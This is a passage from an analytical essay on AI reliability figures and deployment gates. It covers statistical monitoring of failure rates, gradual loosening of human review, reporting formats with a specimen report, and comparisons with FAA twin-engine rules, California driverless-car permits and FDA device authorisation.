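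A long good record can also delay the alarm. If the system has completed 10,000 tasks with a failure rate of 1.45%, and the rate then rises to 3.95%, the average since deployment takes about 2,800 more tasks to pass 2%. An operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step, but with each test set at 5%, the average time to a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 20 results. Each test would need a far stricter setting to be useful.

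The method requires data on which results were wrong, though this data can arrive late. User complaints are an unreliable source because they fall when people stop checking. A random audit would avoid this problem, but if auditors examine one task in every hundred, an alarm that requires 400 audited results will take 40,000 tasks to trigger.

Failures may also come in clusters, for instance when a faulty update affects many customers on the same day. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence between successive results can undermine standard monitoring methods. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee for changing conditions assumes independent results, so clustered failures could cause more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

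### Loosening controls in small steps

An institution may not want to wait until the failure rate passes its limit. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to loosen controls gradually while accounting for people's reactions. Their example is a bank that automatically approves applicants with a low predicted risk of default and sends the rest to human reviewers.

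The bank starts with the safest threshold, under which every application gets a human review. It then collects data and considers a looser threshold. Before changing to it, the bank adds together three quantities:

- the error rate that the looser threshold would have produced on the latest applicants
- an allowance for sampling error
- an allowance for how much applicants might change their behaviour, which grows with the size of the step.

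The bank can use the new threshold only if the total is within its risk limit. It repeats the process until the possible steps become very small. If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the risk stays within the limit at every stage and the final threshold is not much stricter than necessary.

A firm could use the same procedure to decide how much work an AI agent may do without review. Suppose the firm accepts uncaught errors in at most 3% of tasks, and estimates that the rate on recent work would have been 2% if it had reviewed ten percentage points fewer tasks. Adding allowances of 0.4 points for sampling error and 0.5 points for changes in behaviour gives 2.9%, so the firm can reduce review by that amount. It would then collect new data before considering a further reduction.

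Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public set of credit records, with 2,000 cases at each step and a risk limit of 30%. To simulate the applicants' response, they lowered an applicant's predicted risk by 0.3 if that would secure automatic approval. The procedure kept the risk within the limit, as expected from the theory, and also did so with some allowances for behaviour that were too small for the guarantee to apply. In a second test, they used 10,000 cases per step to control the average loss in the worst 10% of cases.

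The researchers chose the rule that the simulated applicants followed, but a real institution would not know how strongly its applicants respond. The guarantee requires an upper bound on the strength of that response, which Li and colleagues suggest estimating from knowledge of the field. If the estimate is too low, the risk can exceed the guaranteed limit. If it is very high, the steps become tiny, and the procedure may never move beyond reviewing everything.

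Low risk limits also need much more data. With a limit of 1%, 2,000 cases per step and up to 100 steps, the allowance for sampling error alone would be about 0.7 percentage points. The procedure assumes that the latest data show the full response to the current threshold. If reviewers gradually become less careful, a step could look safe when the firm takes it and unsafe six months later.

The procedure works only for an institution that controls how people use the system. A hospital can decide which scans need a second reader, and a developer can limit which tasks its agent accepts. But an outside tester who publishes a failure rate cannot make readers increase their use in small steps.

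## Rules for publishing figures and for expanding use

Conditions attached to a reliability figure affect only the people who read them. A regulator, employer or developer that controls a system can also forbid a new use until someone has shown how often the system fails in that use, which also restricts people who never read the figure.

### What should accompany a figure

Burnell and colleagues want developers to break results down by every feature known or suspected to affect performance, and to release the result for each test item. They cite a breast-screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might decide it no longer needed a human reader and would then miss those cancers.

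Readers can regroup item-by-item results to match their own work, but small groups can produce false patterns. Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks of every kind, and someone splits 1,000 results into 40 groups of 25. On average, at least one group will have a failure rate of 24% or more by chance. Releasing every item also lets developers train on the test, so a tester could instead publish the counts for each category and show the items only to auditors.

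In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose reporting twelve measures alongside accuracy. These cover whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, how well it handles faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and found that most of the other measures had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

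Their consistency score helps show how much a figure depends on the usage mix. For each task, the score is $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance on every task, so over many runs it scores 0.64. The other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The first agent's success rate stays the same if the mix of these tasks changes, but the second agent's falls if users bring more of the tasks it always fails. A high consistency score is therefore a reason to ask which tasks failed.

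Lin and colleagues suggest that evaluators begin with the claim they want a figure to support, then specify the exposure, the conditions of use, how failures are recorded and who controls the data. They call this an "evaluation contract". These points are best settled before launch, because a developer that never logged how many tasks of each kind people attempted may be unable to work it out later.

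Mukundan and colleagues' "Validity Case" ties evidence to permitted uses. They say that if the evidence turns out not to support a claim, the institution should narrow the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act legally requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and the assumptions behind the data, according to Mukundan and colleagues, while Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that deploy a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Those organisations know their own mix of tasks, so they could make good use of per-context rates. But a benchmark score for a general coding agent may fall outside the high-risk rules. In the United States, a voluntary framework from the standards agency NIST recommends responding when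 people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

### A specimen report

A report for the made-up system that fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | An error that makes the finished work unusable, whether or not the user notices |
| System version | Version 3.2, with web search switched on |
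| Exposure | 1,000,000 tasks in September 2026, of which auditors graded 20,000 |
| Routine tasks | 1% failed (190 of 19,000; 95% interval 0.9% to 1.2%) |
| Hard tasks (over an hour's work for a skilled person) | 10% failed (100 of 1,000; 95% interval 8.3% to 12.0%) |
| Usage mix | 95% routine, 5% hard |
| Overall failure rate | 1.45% at this mix, plus 0.09 points for each extra percentage point of hard tasks |
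| Supervision | Users caught 400 of 500 planted errors, and the same share in both contexts, so about 0.29% of tasks had uncaught failures |
| Untested uses | Payments, medical advice and tasks of more than eight hours: failure rate unknown |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the version or tools change, hard tasks exceed 10% of use, or users catch fewer than 70% of planted errors |

A firm with 30% hard tasks, whose staff catch 60% of errors, can work out from this report that about 3.7% of its tasks will fail and 1.5% will have failures that staff miss. Its rate of uncaught failures will therefore be five times the published one. The report gives no rate for payments, so a firm that wants the system to make them should run its own tests first.

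If the share of hard tasks rises, the publisher can recalculate the overall rate without new tests. For example, the rate is 1.9% when 10% of tasks are hard. If the AI is updated to a new version, the publisher has to test both kinds of task again. After publication, the publisher also has to keep logging the share of hard tasks and planting errors to see how many users catch. Otherwise, nobody will know when hard tasks exceed 10% of use or when users catch fewer than 70% of errors.

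### Whether anyone reads the details

There is very little evidence about who reads the detailed report behind an AI reliability figure. No study appears to have measured how many people do, or whether they then use the system differently. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks for AI systems. These developers often did not know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had published. One thought that companies often publicised such tests for PR. Those working in industry relied on user logs, feedback and their own attempts to make a system misbehave. The five were recruited through social media and the researchers' contacts, and may not be typical. They also produce safety results, so their answers tell us little about the people who read them.

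Cases from earlier sections suggest that the conditions attached to a figure get lost as it spreads. Headlines about NHTSA's 40% figure left out the footnote on which miles it covered, and lawyers and a court kept quoting the 2024 error rates for legal research tools after the products had changed. Software libraries carry version numbers and notices when they are out of date, but Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no equivalent.

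The most important condition should therefore be part of the figure. "Fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones" is short enough for a headline and harder to misapply than "1.45%". A developer could also show the 10% rate in the product whenever a user starts a hard task. That might not be enough either, since the warnings in the experiment with photographs of American cities did not detectably improve people's decisions.

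### Why publishers prefer one number

A developer that publishes the specimen report shows customers "10%" while a rival advertises 1.45%, even though the rival may be no better on hard tasks. Researchers face similar pressures. Burnell and colleagues say that leaderboards reward a single high score, and that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems if they release detailed results. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Requiring everyone to use the same format would remove the disadvantage of being the first to publish, and journals, funders, regulators and large customers could all require one.

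Even with a common format, publishers could manipulate their figures if each could define its own contexts. Suppose 5,000 of 95,000 routine tasks are slightly awkward and fail 4% of the time. If the developer relabels these as hard, the failure rate on routine tasks falls from 1% to 0.83%, and the rate on hard tasks falls from 10% to 7%. Both published rates improve, although the system is the same and the overall rate is still 1.45%. Publishers therefore need to keep definitions fixed between reports or recalculate the old rates under the new definitions.

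Developers can also reasonably object that their usage data are commercially sensitive, since the mix of tasks may reveal which customers they are winning. The per-context rates reveal much less, and readers with a different mix need them. Developers could keep their own mix private and publish an overall rate for a standard mix instead. An auditor would then have to check whether hard tasks had passed the 10% share at which the report expires, because outsiders couldn't tell.

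Aviation regulators already receive data of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers of long-range twin-engine aircraft to report how much each airline flies them and how far from an airport the airline is allowed to fly them. When the operator holds the best data, as Waymo does, Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data, because a proper evaluation would often be impossible without the operator.

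### Longer flights for twin-engine aircraft

A developer can hold a failure rate down by limiting use, without persuading anyone. Under the strong response described earlier, republishing made the hypothetical system's failure rate swing between 1% and 5.05%. If the developer caps hard tasks at 20% of the total, the rate swings only between 2.62% and 2.80%. No published figure can push it above 2.80% as long as the two per-context rates stay the same.

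Airlines have worked under a limit like this for decades. If a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine, it has to reach an airport on the remaining one, so US rules kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport unless the FAA gave special permission. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 minutes from 1988. The 2007 rule made even longer diversions possible.

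Longer diversions require more reliable engines. The approval thresholds below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the airline thresholds come from the FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. All are rates of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months.

| Longest diversion | Maximum rate for approval, across the world fleet | Rate above which an airline must review its operations |
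|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the 120-minute approval, a manufacturer whose rate is above 0.02 must also list the repairs and other changes that would bring it down to 0.02. Some regional exceptions apply.

A simple calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. If each engine fails independently at a rate of *λ* per hour, the flight lasts *F* hours and a diversion takes *T* hours, the chance of losing both engines is roughly

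$$2F\lambda \times \lambda T$$

The first part is the chance that either engine fails during the flight, and the second is the chance that the other fails before landing. The risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate. Consider an eight-hour flight that is always the maximum distance from an airport. The risk is about one in 12 million for a 120-minute diversion at a rate of 0.05, and one in 52 million for a 180-minute diversion at 0.02. When the limit rose from 120 to 180 minutes, an 18% lower shutdown rate would have kept the risk constant, but the FAA required a 60% lower rate.

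The usual route to approval also requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, that allows five shutdowns. If all those hours fall within the 12 months, an engine whose true rate is twice that has about a 7% chance of passing.

The rate is much noisier for a single airline. In an FAA example, ten aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. If the true rate is 0.01, such an airline has about a 52% chance of exceeding 0.01 in a given year through bad luck, and about a 17% chance of exceeding 0.02, the actual trigger for an airline with the longest diversions. An airline that exceeds its trigger has 30 days to report its findings and its response. The FAA says it will not revoke permission solely because of a high rate, but it can shorten the permitted diversion or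 revoke approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme.

Long flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its level in the 1980s. The FAA credits better designs and the maintenance that manufacturers introduced to keep the rate below the limit. Engines might have improved anyway, and there was no comparison group. Still, the published failure rate improved while people relied on it for increasingly demanding flights, probably in part because manufacturers would have lost permission for those flights if it had got worse.

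### When the average misses the dangerous case

The shutdown rate counts all flights by an aircraft type, including those that never go far from an airport. An engine can therefore have a low average rate and still be unsafe for a long diversion. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes such a problem with some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787.

When one engine stops, pilots normally increase the thrust of the other. In these engines, prolonged high thrust could make certain compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency until they cracked and failed. The diversion therefore made the second engine more likely to fail. The simple calculation above assumes that the second engine keeps its usual failure rate, so it would have been far too optimistic. If high thrust raised that rate 50-fold, the risk of losing both engines would also rise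 50-fold. The average failure rate would hardly change, because engines spend so little of their time in diversions.

The FAA cut the permitted diversion time for the affected aircraft from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). It acted without waiting for public comments and gave operators three days to change their flight manuals. The aircraft could keep flying on shorter routes. The FAA could make such a precise change because it understood both how and how often the engine failed.

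A firm that relies on staff to take over when its AI agent fails should also ask whether they can keep up if it fails on many tasks at once. They may be too busy to catch errors at their usual rate, and an average from normal weeks will not show this.

### Permits for driverless cars and medical devices

California requires companies to test driverless vehicles for a minimum number of miles before they can apply to offer a commercial service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* gives the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles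 and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

The mileage alone cannot show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about 60 per million miles, and the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison is 3.77 per million. Almost all of the assurance must therefore come from the safety case, which is harder for outsiders to judge than a shutdown rate.

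According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the department can revoke a permit if it finds an "imminent hazard" or an unreasonable risk, a term the rules do not define. This gives officials more discretion than a numerical threshold would. They can respond to dangers that an average doesn't show, as the department did when it barred Waymo from freeways, but companies find their decisions harder to predict. Companies also need a modified permit for certain changes. Local officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

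The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated use. A company that sells software to help radiologists read scans generally needs new authorisation before it can market the software for reading scans without a radiologist. But US law generally lets doctors use a device for other purposes when treating their own patients. The rules therefore restrict manufacturers' claims much more than doctors' actions, so they would not stop doctors from using a device more widely if a reassuring accuracy figure led them to.

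| Gate | What it measures | Who can withdraw permission | Can users step outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine aircraft | Engine shutdown rate, design and maintenance | FAA | Not legally; airlines must plan every route within the limit |
| Driverless cars in California | Test miles and a safety case | DMV | Passengers cannot; the company needs a new or modified permit |
| US medical devices | Evidence for the intended use | FDA | Doctors often can |
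| A firm's own AI agents, as Rabanser and colleagues propose | Consistency and safety scores | The firm's managers | Staff can, unless the software prevents it |

Most AI assistants are closer to medical devices than to aircraft in this respect. A developer can say that its chatbot is not for legal advice, but anyone can ask it a legal question. Gates are more practical for agents that need to be given access, because a firm can, for example, withhold the password to its payment system until the agent passes a test.

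### The cost of waiting

While a new use waits for approval, people go without its benefits and nobody learns how the system performs in it. Aviation regulators faced this problem when Boeing wanted the 777 to fly long routes from its first day in service. In 1994, the FAA set conditions under which the aircraft could get 180-minute approval at certification, without the usual service record (FAA, 2003). Boeing had to show that the new design was free of the flaws that had caused trouble in earlier aircraft, and to put the engines and other systems through much harder tests. A later option requires most of those tests and only 15,000 engine-hours of service, 6% of the usual number.

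AI developers need something similar, because they often replace a model before it can build up a year's record. But tests before release are weaker evidence for a language model than they were for Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew why earlier engines had failed and could test each repair, while a developer who retrains a language model can seldom show that a particular fault is gone.

A firm can also collect data before it expands an agent's use, by running a pilot in which the agent does the new work and people check every result. If the agent's true failure rate on hard tasks is 10%, a firm that reviews about 600 of them has an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 12%. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 150 hours. The pilot measures how often the agent fails but provides little evidence of how carefully staff will check its work afterward.

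How strict the gate should be depends on what happens when the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable working alone. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that for high-stakes work without review, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, showing even 99.9% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. They also warn that developers could tune agents to the scores, and that firms could use a pass to justify deploying an agent too early.

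Exceptions can reduce the burden of a strict limit. In 2000 the FAA let airlines plan for diversions of up to 207 minutes instead of 180, but only over the North Pacific, and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal route. A firm could likewise let an agent take on hard tasks early where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as drafting code that is not yet in use.
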